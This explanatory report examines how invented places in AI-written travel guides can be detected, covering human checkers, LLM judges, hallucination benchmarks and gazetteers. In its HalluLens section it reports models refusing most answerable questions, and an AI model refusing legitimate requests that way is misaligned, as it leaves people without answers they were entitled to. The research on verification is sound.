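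It's uncertain how far the percentages apply to a guidebook. The claims were scientific, and checking one could mean comparing several technical papers, sometimes for hours. Checking whether a park exists takes less reading, but there may be no sources on it. The hidden claims were also mostly false, unlike the names in a typical guide. The overall scores don't measure how often students wrongly rejected true claims.

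Producing a set of 944 claims from 20 reports also took more than 400 hours, including time from the researchers' own annotators. The unaided round took about two-thirds of the experts' time on the test claims, and the audits took less time as fewer disputes were left to settle.

### Help that misleads

The students in that study were specialists who knew the checker could be wrong. A model's explanation may do more harm when the reader is less prepared to question it. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *To Believe or Not To Believe*, asked people to check answers that an AI system had supposedly extracted from news articles about threatened animals. About 30% of the answers were wrong. One placed a study in Alberta, Canada, when it had taken place in Scotland. The researchers edited the false answers to be as specific as the true ones, so that people couldn't identify them by style.

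One group had the full article as a PDF. A second saw the three paragraphs that best matched the answer's wording, and a third saw a language model's explanation of why the answer was appropriate. Both the paragraphs and the explanations saved time. People with the paragraphs judged about as accurately as those with the full article, but people with the explanations accepted more answers and missed more errors. There was some preliminary evidence that the explanations did more harm when the answers were complex.

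This was a severe test of explanations, because the prompt required the model to justify every answer, even the false ones. Sometimes the model instead explained why an answer was wrong. A judge that has to weigh both sides might mislead people less. But explanations often make people more likely to agree with a model, whether or not it is right, according to several studies cited in *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026). Some remedies reduced people's reliance on the model in general without helping them tell when to trust it.

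Showing people the evidence seems safer if they read it. *Show me the evidence* (2026) notes that explanations with links reduced overreliance in some studies, although few people opened the sources. In its own experiment, people saw a model's verdict on a claim and how certain the model was, and could click to reveal two passages of evidence. Some also saw an explanation of the verdict or of the model's uncertainty. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), which summarises the study, reports that they found explanations especially useful when the model was right or highly certain. The link with certainty is a concern because a model can be certain about a fact it invented.

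A search judge checking a travel guide could show the editor the page about the thermal pool at Hastings, and report separately that it found no page about springs at Weldborough. The editor could then decide whether to call the hotel. If the editor instead read an argument that hot springs are plausible in northeast Tasmania, they would probably be less likely to call.

### Why long passages are hard to check

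People often look for bad writing to spot hallucinations. In a survey for *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), 68% of participants reported encountering hallucinations, and more than half of them named poor content quality as the main sign. Looking for bad writing would not have helped with Amberlihisar or the Tasmanian list, which read like ordinary encyclopedia and travel writing.

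Confident writing makes readers less critical. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) compared the errors that crowd workers and experts found in a model's answers. The researchers varied how assertive the answers were by changing the model's instructions. Crowd workers missed factual errors, and missed more when the answer was assertive. Asking the model to be less assertive narrowed the gap between crowd workers and experts, but it also raised the share of cases in which the model failed to answer from 3.5% to 24%.

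*Epistemic Integrity in Large Language Models* (2024) found almost no relationship between how assertive a model's explanation sounded and how certain the model was internally, so readers may be wrong to trust an answer because it sounds assertive. The correlation was 0.064, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Another model scored the assertiveness, and its scores agreed fairly well with people's own ratings, with a correlation of 0.55.

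The evidence on fatigue is mixed. *Can Humans Tell?* (2026) asked people to judge whether news items were real and whether a person or a machine had written them. Participants improved at first, but after about 30 items their accuracy fell and they increasingly answered "fake". A tired guidebook reader might therefore flag more real places as invented, as well as miss more invented ones. *Can Humans Detect AI?* (2026) found no clear fatigue effect when people judged which of two documents was more likely to be written by a human. They picked the study's control document about 46% of the time in the early, middle and late parts of a session. Guessing would have given 50%, so they may have had little skill for fatigue to reduce.

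Neither task involved looking for an invented name in one long text. The closest evidence is pilot work by Huang and colleagues, in which annotators concentrated well on the first several claims in a report but did worse as they continued. The team therefore gave the students only a sample of each report and an interface that let them stop and resume. Huang and colleagues report no figures for the decline, so it's hard to say how many place names an editor can check before needing a break.

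People may also be less likely to notice a false detail when the details around it are true. In the experiment by Nahar and colleagues, people rated answers with minor hallucinations as more accurate than answers with major ones. An invented park in an otherwise correct guide is a minor error in this sense, even if it sends a traveler to the wrong place.

Spot checks don't solve the problem. Suppose an editor checks 20 names at random from a guide with 200, of which four are invented. The chance that none of the four is among the 20 is

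*(180 × 179 × 178 × 177) / (200 × 199 × 198 × 197) ≈ 0.65*

So about two times in three, even an editor who makes no mistakes would find no invented facts and might conclude that the guide was accurate.

### Scoring a judge against human labels

Human errors also affect how good a judge appears to be. Suppose a person labels the same guide and finds only two of the four invented names, marking the others as real. A perfect judge would flag all four. Against these labels, its recall would be 100%, but two of its flags would count as false alarms, so its measured precision would be 50%. A worse judge that missed the same two names would score 100% on both.

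If the errors are unrelated, mistakes in the labels also make good and bad judges look more alike. For a yes-or-no question, let *a* be the judge's true accuracy and *e* the share of labels that are wrong. The judge agrees with a label when both are right or both are wrong, so

*agreement = a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e*

If 23% of labels are wrong, as estimated for the crowd workers, a perfect judge would agree with 77% of them and a judge with 90% accuracy would agree with about 72%. A ten-point difference in accuracy would therefore appear as a difference of about five points in agreement. Human and model errors may well be related, though, because people and models can both accept a confident description of a plausible but invented place. Agreement could then make a judge look better than it is.

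This makes small differences in agreement hard to interpret. For example, *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* reports that a newer checker, BAFE, agrees with human annotators more often than SAFE does. BAFE may well be better, but agreement is weaker evidence for this than a test with known answers.

Testers can plant errors so that they know the correct answers in advance, and an invented park is as easy to plant as a wrong date. The planted names must resemble the ones that models invent, or the test will measure a different skill. People can also re-examine only the cases where the judge and the labels disagree. Huang and colleagues estimated that auditing three-quarters of the disputes in each round would have raised accuracy to 89.5%, almost as high as auditing them all. But nobody would then re-examine an invented fortress that both the person and the judge had accepted.

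## Does a stronger judge make up for missing evidence?

A publisher whose closed-book judge keeps missing invented places could pay for a stronger model or give the judge something to check the text against. People who trust a model's memory expect a stronger model to help a good deal, while those who want the judge to look things up expect it to help little. Kumar and colleagues compared the two options in an October 2026 preprint.

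### Three judges, with and without the source

The judges were Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and two Anthropic models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Opus, the most capable of the three, costs about 17 times as much as Gemini for the text it reads and 10 times as much for the text it writes. Each judge checked the same items with and without the source document.

The team took 100 claims from each of the eleven parts of LLM-AggreFact, a collection of claims that people have labelled as supported or not supported by a document. It also took 300 answers, 250 with errors and 50 without, from RAGTruth, a collection of AI assistants' answers in which annotators marked the wrong passages. The team scored the judges by F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is 1 for a perfect judge. The table gives the range across the three judges.

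| Measure | Without the source | With the source |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy on 1,100 claims | 0.565 to 0.587 | 0.775 to 0.795 |
| F1 on RAGTruth | 0.185 to 0.217 | 0.336 to 0.476 |
| Share of the text flagged in error-free answers | 73% to 80% | 25% to 57% |

The more expensive judge did hardly any better. Without the documents, the judges' balanced accuracy on the claims differed by at most 0.022, whereas adding the documents raised it by about 0.2. On RAGTruth, Opus scored 0.217 without the source, while a mid-tier judge scored 0.336 with it. Gemini without the source even beat Haiku, the more capable model. The team acknowledges that three judges are too few to show that no model could do better.

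Much of the benefit came from fewer false alarms. The judge wrongly flagged 43% of supported claims without the document and 15% with it. These rates and the balanced accuracies imply that the judge also caught more of the unsupported claims with the document, between 70% and 74% compared with a little under 60% without it.

Kumar and colleagues also gave the closed-book judge a detector for contradictions among an answer's own statements. False alarms fell from 12.4 to 4.3 per error-free answer, but recall also fell, from 65% to 30%, because the wrong answers, like the Tasmanian article, were mostly consistent with themselves.

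A much weaker program did well once it had the source. It used a small model that only decides whether one statement follows from another, and combined the model's verdicts into a graph linking each claim to the evidence for it. On 390 RAGTruth answers, the program found 92.7% of the marked errors, compared with 91.5% for Gemini with the source, and raised a quarter fewer false alarms. It failed on summaries, where it treated paraphrases as errors and flagged 92% of the correct summaries.

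### When more material did not help

Giving the judge the source article had more mixed results on FRANK, a collection of news summaries with a label on each sentence. Without the article, Gemini flagged 93% of the false sentences and 80% of the correct ones. With the article, it flagged only 31% of the correct sentences, but its recall on false sentences fell by about 8 percentage points. Balanced accuracy still rose from 0.565 to 0.769, so recall alone would wrongly suggest that the article made the judge worse.

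The team then gave the judge a correct summary written by a person, alongside the article. Balanced accuracy dropped to 0.618, and the share of correct sentences wrongly flagged rose to 70%. The judge seems to have flagged whatever the human summary left out, even though a good summary leaves out most of an article. A judge given a reliable but short guide to northeast Tasmania might make the same mistake by flagging every real place that the guide omits. However, on questions with a single correct answer, a reference answer helped even more than the background text did.

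An irrelevant document caused more false alarms than no document. On RAGTruth, the judge raised 12.4 false alarms per error-free answer with no source, 7.5 with the correct source, and 20.9 with another item's source of the same length. It also caught more errors with the wrong source than with none, 76% instead of 61%, but probably because it flagged more of everything. A search judge that opens the wrong page could also raise more false alarms.

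Evidence can be short if it is relevant. With only the three source sentences nearest to each claim, about 11% of the source, the judge kept 98% of its recall but raised slightly more false alarms. When the judge had to cite a numbered source sentence for every error it reported, it raised fewer false alarms and lost almost no recall.

How much the source helps also depends on the kind of error. Kumar and colleagues sorted 49 categories of error by where the evidence for each lay. Having the source raised recall by an average of 21 percentage points when the evidence was entirely outside the text, and lowered it by 10 when the evidence was entirely inside. An invented spring is the kind of error that gains most. But the pattern is fragile, and leaving out two sets of translations weakens it below the level the team had set in advance.

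### Acting on the judge's complaints

If a publisher lets the writing model revise the guide automatically whenever the judge flags a problem, a false alarm may lead the model to delete a real place.

Kumar and colleagues measured such damage by having models revise their own answers based on a judge's feedback, then scoring the revisions without a judge. One test used instructions with requirements that a program can check, such as a length limit. The figures below show the share of requirements met or answers correct before and after one round of revision.

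| Feedback | Instructions | Questions with background text |
|---|---|---|
| Before revision | 84% | 77% |
| Judge without the source | 70% | 73% |
| No feedback, only a request to revise | 87% | 74% |
| Judge with the source | 88% | 78% |

On the instructions, the writer fixed 90 requirements and broke 331 after feedback from the closed-book judge. When simply asked to revise, it fixed 98 and broke 56. Over three rounds of the judge's feedback on a smaller sample, the share of requirements met fell from 85% to 68%.

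This was an extreme test, since the judge had not seen the instructions at all. In a milder version, the judge saw the user's request but not the detailed requirements, and its feedback still lowered the share of requirements met by 8 points. Simply asking for a revision, without feedback, raised that share by about 6 points on the same answers.

The question-answering task is closer to checking a travel guide, because the judge saw both the question and the answer and lacked only the background text. Without that text, the judge's feedback made the answers worse, but only about as much as simply asking for a revision did, so the experiment can't show that the judge's complaints caused the harm. The benefit of having the source also varied by judge. With the source, Gemini's feedback improved the answers by about 1 point, which could be chance, and Haiku's improved them by about 16.

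On arithmetic problems, asking the model to revise without feedback reduced the share of correct solutions the most, from 88% to 69%. With the closed-book judge's feedback, the share fell only to 85%. Asking a model to revise without feedback is therefore not a safe default either.

### A document is not the world

Kumar and colleagues work at a company, Hosho, and recorded their predictions in a private repository that outsiders can't yet inspect. Nobody outside the team has had much time to repeat the work. Two of the three judges are in the same price tier, so the comparison across capability depends largely on Opus.

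A more serious limit for this question is the kind of error the benchmarks test. LLM-AggreFact and RAGTruth count a claim as wrong if it disagrees with a particular document, even if the claim is true. More training data wouldn't help Opus determine which three passages an assistant retrieved, but it could help Opus judge whether a hot spring exists, because a larger model may well have been trained on the guidebook that mentions it. The flat scores from Gemini to Opus are therefore weak evidence about how much more Opus has learned about Tasmania.

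Another of their experiments compares memory with evidence, but it tests models that write answers rather than models that judge them. Two models answered 500 questions from memory and then with background text.

| Model | From memory | With half the text | With all the text | With an unrelated text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32% | 78% | 93% | 20% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 45% | 81% | 95% | 20% |

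The stronger model knew more, which gave it a lead of 13 points. Evidence raised each model's score by at least 50 points, and with all the background text the two models scored almost the same. But that text contained the information they needed to answer, and an editor checking whether a remote spring exists may find no such text.

The judge's memory could even lead it to reject correct answers. On questions from the same collection, Gemini flagged 54% of the correct answers when it saw the question and answer, and 20% when it saw the answer alone. Kumar and colleagues suspect that seeing the question led the judge to form its own answer and reject anything different. The two prompts were also worded differently, so this explanation is only a guess.

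### Real and invented names in six cities

In *Mitigating Geospatial Knowledge Hallucination in Large Language Models*, Wang, Feng and colleagues (2025) tested whether models can tell real places from invented ones. They took real places from two public databases, OpenStreetMap and Foursquare's open list of places. To get invented places, they asked Llama-3.1-405B, a large open model from Meta, for plausible names and removed any that matched an entry in their data. A real café missing from both databases could therefore have been counted as invented.

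They turned the names into multiple-choice questions for a benchmark called GeoHaluBench. One question asks which of these is a point of interest in Beijing: Silver Spoon Cafe, Haidian Library or "none of the other options". The library is real, and Llama invented the café. Other questions cover places' attributes and how places relate to each other. The table shows the share of correct answers on the questions about the places themselves.

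| Model | Beijing | London | New York | Cairo | Kabul | Sucre |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 46.7% | 43.0% | 51.5% | 48.8% | 48.2% | 49.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 44.7% | 47.7% | 58.0% | 49.2% | 56.0% | 55.3% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 39.3% | 46.8% | 57.7% | 49.0% | 59.8% | 52.5% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 39.8% | 41.0% | 51.0% | 43.7% | 40.7% | 46.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 41.8% | 34.0% | 43.3% | 41.5% | 35.0% | 40.0% |
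| Random choice | 41.0% | 43.2% | 41.0% | 43.7% | 41.7% | 39.3% |

These scores are poor. The best model on Beijing, Gemini 2.0 Flash, scored 47.7%, less than seven points above random choice. GPT-4o scored 40.8% there, and a Qwen model with half a billion parameters beat one with 72 billion. The published scores are consistent with about 600 such questions per city, so a gap of a few points between two models could be due to chance.

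Llama-3.3-70B beat the 8-billion-parameter Llama by 7 to 25 points in every city except Beijing. It is also a newer model, so its larger size may not explain the whole difference. Even its best score, 59.8% in Kabul, would leave a publisher with many wrong verdicts.

Wang and colleagues found that models chose "none of the other options" rather than an invention more often than expected. The researchers attribute most of the errors to missing knowledge. A judge with this tendency would raise false alarms about real places, as the recognition formula predicts when coverage is low.

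They also conclude that models hallucinate more about less documented cities. The overall scores for Cairo, Kabul and Sucre are lower than New York's, but scores don't consistently fall as cities become more obscure. Across the seven models tested in all six cities, 17 of the 21 scores for those three cities are higher than the same model's score for Beijing. The models did worse there mainly on how places relate to each other. Perhaps Llama's inventions were less convincing for Kabul and Sucre than for Beijing, or perhaps the databases list mostly prominent places in Kabul and Sucre.

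The format also differs from checking a guide because the models had to choose immediately from a short list, without reasoning first. In a second version, they could answer "cannot determine", but models that often did so tended to fall in the ranking. This creates the same incentive to guess that Kalai and colleagues found in other benchmarks.

Training a small model on the task improved its score more than increasing model size had in most of the cities. Wang and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on thousands of statements about places that they had labelled as factual or hallucinated. Its score rose from 40.5% to 57.2% on the version of the place questions that allowed "cannot determine". None of the training examples was identical to a test question. The model may have learned more about the city, or it may have learned what Llama-3.1-405B's inventions look like, which might not help it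 detect inventions from another source.

### Caution and knowledge

A model can avoid accepting invented names by doubting all names, including real ones. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) measured both errors in 13 models.

They invented names in two ways. For animals, plants, bacteria and medicines, they mixed words from real names and checked the results against a database, which gave 8,000 names. For businesses, events and products, they had two language models invent names and a third combine them, then removed any that turned up in a web search. This gave 1,950 names, including a Hong Kong bookstore called Storyhouse. They then asked each model about the invented things as though they existed. Another model judged whether each reply treated the thing as real, and it agreed with human assessors about 95% of the time.

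In a separate test, the models answered 5,000 short questions that Wikipedia could answer. Refusing one of these was a mistake.

| Model | Accepted mixed-up names | Accepted invented businesses, events and products | Refused answerable questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 19.8% | 6.6% | 83.1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 40.7% | 7.3% | 52.0% |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 11.5% | 2.3% | 56.8% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 66.9% | 14.8% | 20.0% |
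| GPT-4o | 65.9% | 18.7% | 4.1% |
| Mistral-7B | 94.7% | 78.0% | 7.8% |

The smallest Llama did better than GPT-4o on invented names, but it also refused five in six of the questions it should have answered. As a judge, it would probably doubt most of the real places in a guide. GPT-4o rarely refused and answered the most Wikipedia questions correctly (53%), but it accepted two-thirds of the mixed-up names. Llama-3.3-70B came out after Llama-3.1-70B and answered more questions correctly, but it also accepted more inventions of both kinds.

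Size can help. The largest Llama accepted the fewest invented names, and 27% of the answers it gave to Wikipedia questions were wrong, the lowest rate of any model. But it refused more than half of those questions, so part of its success with invented names must come from its tendency to refuse.

Bang and colleagues also divided the Wikipedia questions into ten groups, using links between pages to estimate how well known each topic was. On the least-known topics, the Llama and Claude models refused more often, and GPT-4o and Claude 3 Sonnet gave wrong answers more often when they replied. Llama-3.1-405B's error rate stayed about the same. All the questions came from Wikipedia articles that editors had marked as good, so even the least-known topics were far better documented than most municipal parks.

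Each question mentioned an invented thing as fact, as a travel guide might, but nobody asked the models to check whether the thing existed. A model that goes along with a question about the Storyhouse bookstore might reject the store if asked to look for errors.

### Small changes to true answers

In *ReFACT*, Wang, Preiß and colleagues (2026) did ask models to look for errors. They took highly rated answers from r/AskScience, a moderated science forum on Reddit, and had Google's Gemma 2 27B change one fact in each. It either reversed a statement or replaced a technical term, for example "DNA" with "RNA". Human annotators kept only the changes that were plausible and wrong, which left 1,001 pairs of true and altered answers. Models judged single answers in one test and had to pick the altered answer from each pair in another.

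| Model | Accuracy, one answer | Accuracy, two answers | Replaced term located |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 51% | 53% | 10% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 65% | 71% | 46% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 71% | 56% | 46% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 67% | 50% | 13% |
| GPT-4o | 67% | 60% | 47% |

On single answers, the judges' accuracy rose with model size from chance to about 70%, then levelled off. The 27-billion-parameter Gemma did slightly better than the much larger Llama, perhaps because the altered facts came from an older Gemma model.

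GPT-4o's F1 fell from 0.67 on single answers to 0.53 when it compared two. *ReFACT* presents this drop as a challenge to the use of models as judges of scientific accuracy. The drop is surprising because a judge that sees both versions can find the changed words by comparing them. But F1 can mislead here, because if half the answers contain an error, a judge that flags every answer has an F1 of 0.67. Accuracy is easier to interpret, and GPT-4o's fell only from 67% to 60%, while that of the Gemma model with 12 billion parameters improved.

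The models' attempts to locate the error are more worrying for an editor. When they marked the wrong words in the replacement test, about 61% of their choices were unrelated to the actual error. They often picked a prominent technical term. The share fell only from 67% for the smallest models to 61% for the 70-billion-parameter Llama. In a travel guide, a judge like this might correctly report that an entry contains a mistake but mark the name of a real river as the error.

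Asking for step-by-step reasoning didn't help either. Gemma 3 27B's score on single answers fell from 0.71 to 0.64 when the prompt included worked examples with reasoning. The researchers left out search to measure what the models knew, so the test can't show how much evidence would have helped. The test also contains no invented names. "RNA" is a real, familiar term in the wrong place, like the Hastings springs in the northeast.

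### What newer models may have changed

GeoHaluBench, *HalluLens* and *ReFACT* tested models from 2024 and early 2025. Newer models may recognize more places, and many now reason at length before answering. They may also be better at declining to answer when they lack information, although the models in *HalluHard* did so more often for invented works than for obscure real ones. Current models may therefore do better than the low scores on Beijing cafés suggest.

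Kumar and colleagues tested a recent model, Opus 4.8, but on finding errors by checking claims against documents. Their flat result, even combined with the older tests of world knowledge, therefore doesn't show that a current model would fail to detect invented places.

The recognition formula can estimate how much better a judge's memory would have to be. In the example with 900 real municipal parks and 100 invented ones, the judge recognised 30% of the real parks, and about 13% of the names it didn't recognise were invented. If a stronger judge recognised 60%, that share would rise to about 21%. A judge would have to recognise about 89% of the real parks before most of the names it didn't recognise were invented. A larger model could reach that level for national parks. For small municipal parks, it would need text that mentions them, and there may be almost none for some parks.

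### Adding a second judge

A publisher could add a second judge from a different company instead of using a stronger one, hoping that it knows different places. Suppose that each judge recognises 30% of the municipal parks and the publisher flags only the names that neither recognises. If the judges' knowledge were independent, together they would recognise 51% of the real parks. The flagged names would then be about 96 inventions and 441 real parks, so 18% of the flags would be right, compared with 13% for one judge. The publisher would need seven such judges for more than half of the flags to be right.

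Adding a second judge would help less in practice, because real judges recognize many of the same places. If the second judge recognized exactly the same parks as the first, it would add nothing. *HalluLens* assumes that most advanced models were trained on Wikipedia, and models from different companies probably share much other web text. A park that nobody has written about is missing from all of their training data.

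It's also unclear whether a model's invented facts are easier to detect for another model or for the model itself. Bang and colleagues noticed that models often recognised that names they had made up did not exist, so the researchers had a third model combine the names. In an earlier preprint, Wang, Preiß and colleagues (2025) warned that a model may detect its own false facts more easily than another model can. Yet Llama-3.1-405B, which wrote the invented names for GeoHaluBench, scored only 36.8% on the Beijing places, below random choice. It may have rejected its own inventions but lost points by failing to recognise the real places beside them.

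## What does it show when no record of a place is found?

How much a failed search shows depends on what it would have found if the place were real. A national park has a legal declaration, a boundary on official maps and photographs by thousands of visitors, so a "national park" with none of these almost certainly doesn't exist. But a real village playground may have left no trace online beyond a line in the council's minutes. People who favour search judges tend to treat a failed search as evidence that a place doesn't exist, while those who want people to check say it often means only that someone has to ask about the place.

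Let *r* be the chance that a search finds a record of a real place of a given kind, and *f* the chance that it finds an apparent record of an invented one. A failed search multiplies the odds that the place is invented by

*(1 − f) / (1 − r)*

This formula is the same as the recognition formula, except that the web replaces the judge's memory. The table applies it to the guidebook with 200 names, four of them invented, so each name starts with a 2% chance of being invented. The values of *r* are illustrative, and *f* is 5% throughout.

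| Kind of place | *r* | Odds multiplied by | Chance it is invented after a failed search |
|---|---|---|---|
| National park | 99.9% | 950 | 95% |
| Popular hot spring | 95% | 19 | 28% |
| Village playground | 40% | 1.6 | 3% |

The description of a place affects *r* too. A real spring that ranked among the best on the island would have reviews and photographs. If the Tasmanian article had described a warm pool known only to a few prospectors, the same failed search would have been much weaker evidence that the place was invented.

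A better judge or more rounds of searching can help only up to a point, because some real places have no record to find. Suppose half of all village playgrounds have some record online and a search finds 80% of those records, which gives the 40% in the table. A perfect search would raise *r* to 50%, and a failed search would then multiply the odds that the playground is invented by 1.9 instead of 1.6.

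### Lists that ought to be complete

Checking a record that should be complete can help more than searching for longer. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, tested AI research programs on false conclusions, and first had to establish that each conclusion was false. Some involved things that don't exist, such as an invented command in a chemistry program. The team accepted that something didn't exist only if it was missing from "a bounded authoritative record reasonably expected to be exhaustive", not just from the results of a web search.

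A government's list of its national parks is complete, because a park becomes a national park only when the government declares it one. A council might also have a complete inventory of its playgrounds and be willing to share it. So a small place isn't necessarily harder to check than a large one, but checking it may require asking the council for the list.

*HalluLens* checked its invented species names against a database and its invented business names with a web search. The database has over 145,000 records, far fewer than the roughly two million species biologists have named, but a random mixture of words from two real names will seldom match a third. The web search is the weaker check. A small Hong Kong bookstore could really be called Storyhouse and have no web page, and the benchmark would then penalise a model for treating it as real.

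### Who has to prove what

Researchers disagree about what a judge should report when it finds no record of a place. *Language models should be subject to repeatable, open, domain-contextualized hallucination benchmarking* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2025) calls a statement hallucinated if it comes without qualifying language and a capable expert judges it incoherent, incorrect or unverified. "Unverified" includes statements that cite no source, or cite one that can't settle the matter. *Does Finetuning with Scientific Data Increase Hallucinations?* (2026) likewise treats unverifiable claims, meaning those that trustworthy sources don't support, as a type of hallucination.

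A case study by Norman and colleagues shows a problem with demanding sources. They compared answers from GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, with experts' answers to 64 questions about medicine and voting. On the medical questions, an automatic scoring program rated the doctor's answers as considerably more likely to be hallucinated than the model's, partly because the doctor cited nothing. When the team asked him for a source, he replied "med school". The researchers rightly blame the metrics. A guide written from memory by someone who grew up near Weldborough would also be more likely to be rated as hallucinated because it cited no sources.

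Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, separate two rules that researchers often confuse. Let *a* be an answer and *R* the reference it is compared with:

- Under the faithfulness rule, *a* is hallucinated if it contains any claim that *R* doesn't support.
- Under the factual rule, *a* is hallucinated only if it contains a claim that *R* contradicts, or a specific claim that is untrue.

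Suppose the question is where Tasmania has a thermal pool, and the reference answer is "Hastings". A model that answers "Hastings, in the south, near some caves" is right, but its answer is hallucinated under the faithfulness rule because the south and the caves aren't in the reference.

The team tested the difference on 900 answers that a person had labelled under the factual rule. Labelling methods that resembled the faithfulness rule mostly erred by flagging sound answers. Rewriting the judge's prompt to ask for factual errors improved its agreement with the human labels in most pairings of judge and writing model. Across the seven judges, which included GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, capability alone didn't determine the size of the bias. The effect is probably smaller for a judge that reads whole web pages, because short reference answers leave out almost everything.

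Even under the factual rule, it is unclear how to label the unrecorded playground. The label depends on whether the claim is true, and an annotator who has found no evidence either way still has to choose a label.

Bang and colleagues instead define a hallucination as output that is inconsistent with the model's training data or with the text it was given, and they treat factual accuracy separately. Under this definition, a model that trained on the tour company's article and repeated its claim about Weldborough would be wrong without hallucinating. This may suit developers who want to know why a model made a mistake, but a tourist looking for the springs needs to know whether they exist.

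### How the choice moves a score

The choice of definition can change a result enormously. For Saeed and Razniewski (2026), in *LLMpedia*, language models wrote about 1.3 million encyclopedia articles from memory. A judge then checked up to ten claims from each article it audited, and labelled each claim supported, refuted or insufficient, the last meaning that the evidence didn't settle it. For articles by GPT-5 mini on subjects that Wikipedia covers, Wikipedia supported 68.4% of the claims, refuted 1.2% and left 30.5% open. These figures give three different hallucination rates:

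| Rule | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|
| Count refuted claims only | 1.2% |
| Leave unverifiable claims out of the total | about 1.7% |
| Count refuted and unverifiable claims | about 32% |

The judge's labels seem fairly reliable. A person reviewed 99 of them, 33 of each kind, and labeled 37 claims supported, 24 refuted and 38 insufficient. The judge had therefore labeled too many claims refuted, so the true share of refuted claims may be lower than 1.2%.

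Nobody knows how many of the unverifiable claims are false. Some must be true, because encyclopedia articles leave out a lot, so the evidence a checker uses matters as much as the rule. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026), a comparison of methods for making models more accurate, rechecked claims in biographies against the subject's Wikipedia article. The share of supported claims fell by about 20 percentage points for methods that produce long answers, and the ranking of the methods changed. The paper's human annotators agreed with one another on only 78% of claims, so even people who can consult evidence often disagree about whether it is enough.

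Obeso and colleagues counted "Insufficient Information" as hallucinated, and a probe trained on such labels learns to flag details that a search couldn't confirm as well as details that are false. That would help with invented places such as Weldborough Hot Springs, but the probe could also learn to flag small playgrounds that are real but that a search can't confirm.

It seems reasonable for a publisher to leave out any place it can't verify, because omitting a real spring does less harm than sending tourists to an imaginary one. But a researcher who counts every unverified place as invented can get an invention rate many times too high. Labeling claims as supported, refuted or unverified serves both purposes. An editor can then delete the refuted claims and phone someone about the unverified ones.

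### What gazetteers contain

A gazetteer seems to offer the bounded record that a web search lacks, but few gazetteers are complete for every kind of place. These four are among the most widely used:

| Gazetteer | Who compiles it | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Geographic Names Information System (GNIS) | The US Geological Survey, with the federal board that approves place names | Places outside the United States, and many man-made features, including parks, which the Survey no longer maintains |
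| OpenStreetMap | Volunteers around the world | Small places in areas with few volunteers |
| GeoNames | A private project that combines official lists and accepts edits from users | Whatever its sources miss |
| World Database on Protected Areas | A UN Environment Programme centre and the International Union for Conservation of Nature, mostly from government reports | City parks and playgrounds, and areas that governments haven't reported |

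What a missing entry shows can therefore depend on the kind of place and where it is. A US mountain missing from GNIS is suspicious because the database's purpose is to record the names of natural features, but a missing US city park is not. OpenStreetMap may show every bench in one town and no playgrounds in the next, so its *r* has to be estimated district by district. An editor could do this by counting how many of a dozen local parks known to be real appear on the map.

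### Checking the name, the type and the location

A useful check compares types and locations as well as names. For Weldborough Hot Springs, it might go as follows.

The checker first puts names into a standard form. Saeed and Razniewski's program ignores capital letters and punctuation, so "U.S." matches "US". For place names, "Mt" also has to match "Mount". Tasmania's best-known peak is officially named kunanyi / Mount Wellington, so a list might give either half. Liawenee also appears as Liaweenee, and a checker that requires an exact match would report a real place as missing because of one letter.

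Looser matching can instead match an invented place to a real one. If the checker accepts names that share most of their letters or words, "Weldborough Hot Springs" may match the village of Weldborough or Weldborough Pass, both of which are real. The checker therefore also compares the type of place. A village and a mountain pass aren't hot springs, so neither entry supports the claim.

The next step is to compare coordinates, which distinguishes places that share a name. Tasmania and England each have a Launceston and a St Helens. Saeed and Razniewski acknowledge that their own system can merge the German city of Dresden with an American place if both appear only as "Dresden". Comparing coordinates also reveals misplaced features. A search for a Tasmanian thermal spring would turn up Hastings, but Hastings is roughly 250 kilometres from Weldborough, so that entry can't support the claim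 either.

The checker can also search by location instead of name, looking for every hot spring within, say, 20 kilometres of Weldborough. This avoids spelling problems and would find a real spring listed under another name. It is also closer to the standard that Zhu and colleagues set, because an official geological survey of springs in the district would be a bounded record. If the survey covered the area thoroughly and listed none, the editor would have good reason to delete the entry.

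Attributes, such as the temperature of the Weld River, still need a separate check.

### Towns that existed only on maps

Gazetteers and maps also contain places that don't exist. In 2008, Mike Nolan, who worked at a nearby university, noticed that Google Maps showed a town called Argleton in what was actually an empty field in Lancashire, England. Websites that used the same map data listed jobs, homes and weather forecasts for Argleton, so a search would have returned plenty of apparent evidence that it existed. Google later removed the town. It is still unclear whether Argleton was a mistake or a trap, which is a false entry that a map company adds to recognise copies of its work.

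Agloe, in New York State, began as a copyright trap. In the 1930s, Otto Lindberg and Ernest Alpers of the map company General Drafting made up the name from their initials and put it at a road junction in the Catskill Mountains. When Agloe later appeared on a map by a rival, Rand McNally, General Drafting suspected copying. But someone had built a shop at the junction and called it the Agloe General Store, after the name on the map. The shop eventually closed. In 2014 the Geological Survey added Agloe to GNIS, a federal database, with a note that it was not official. A checker that ignored the note could mistake Agloe for an official place.

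Such entries are rare, and a publisher who finds a place in GNIS can usually trust the record. They matter more as a warning that invented places get copied. One company's invention ended up on another company's map, and Argleton spread to job and property websites.

### When the search finds a false record

A search can also mislead a judge by finding a page that states the invented fact. A search for Weldborough Hot Springs after the tour company posted its article could have found that article, and a judge that accepted it as evidence would have marked the springs as supported.

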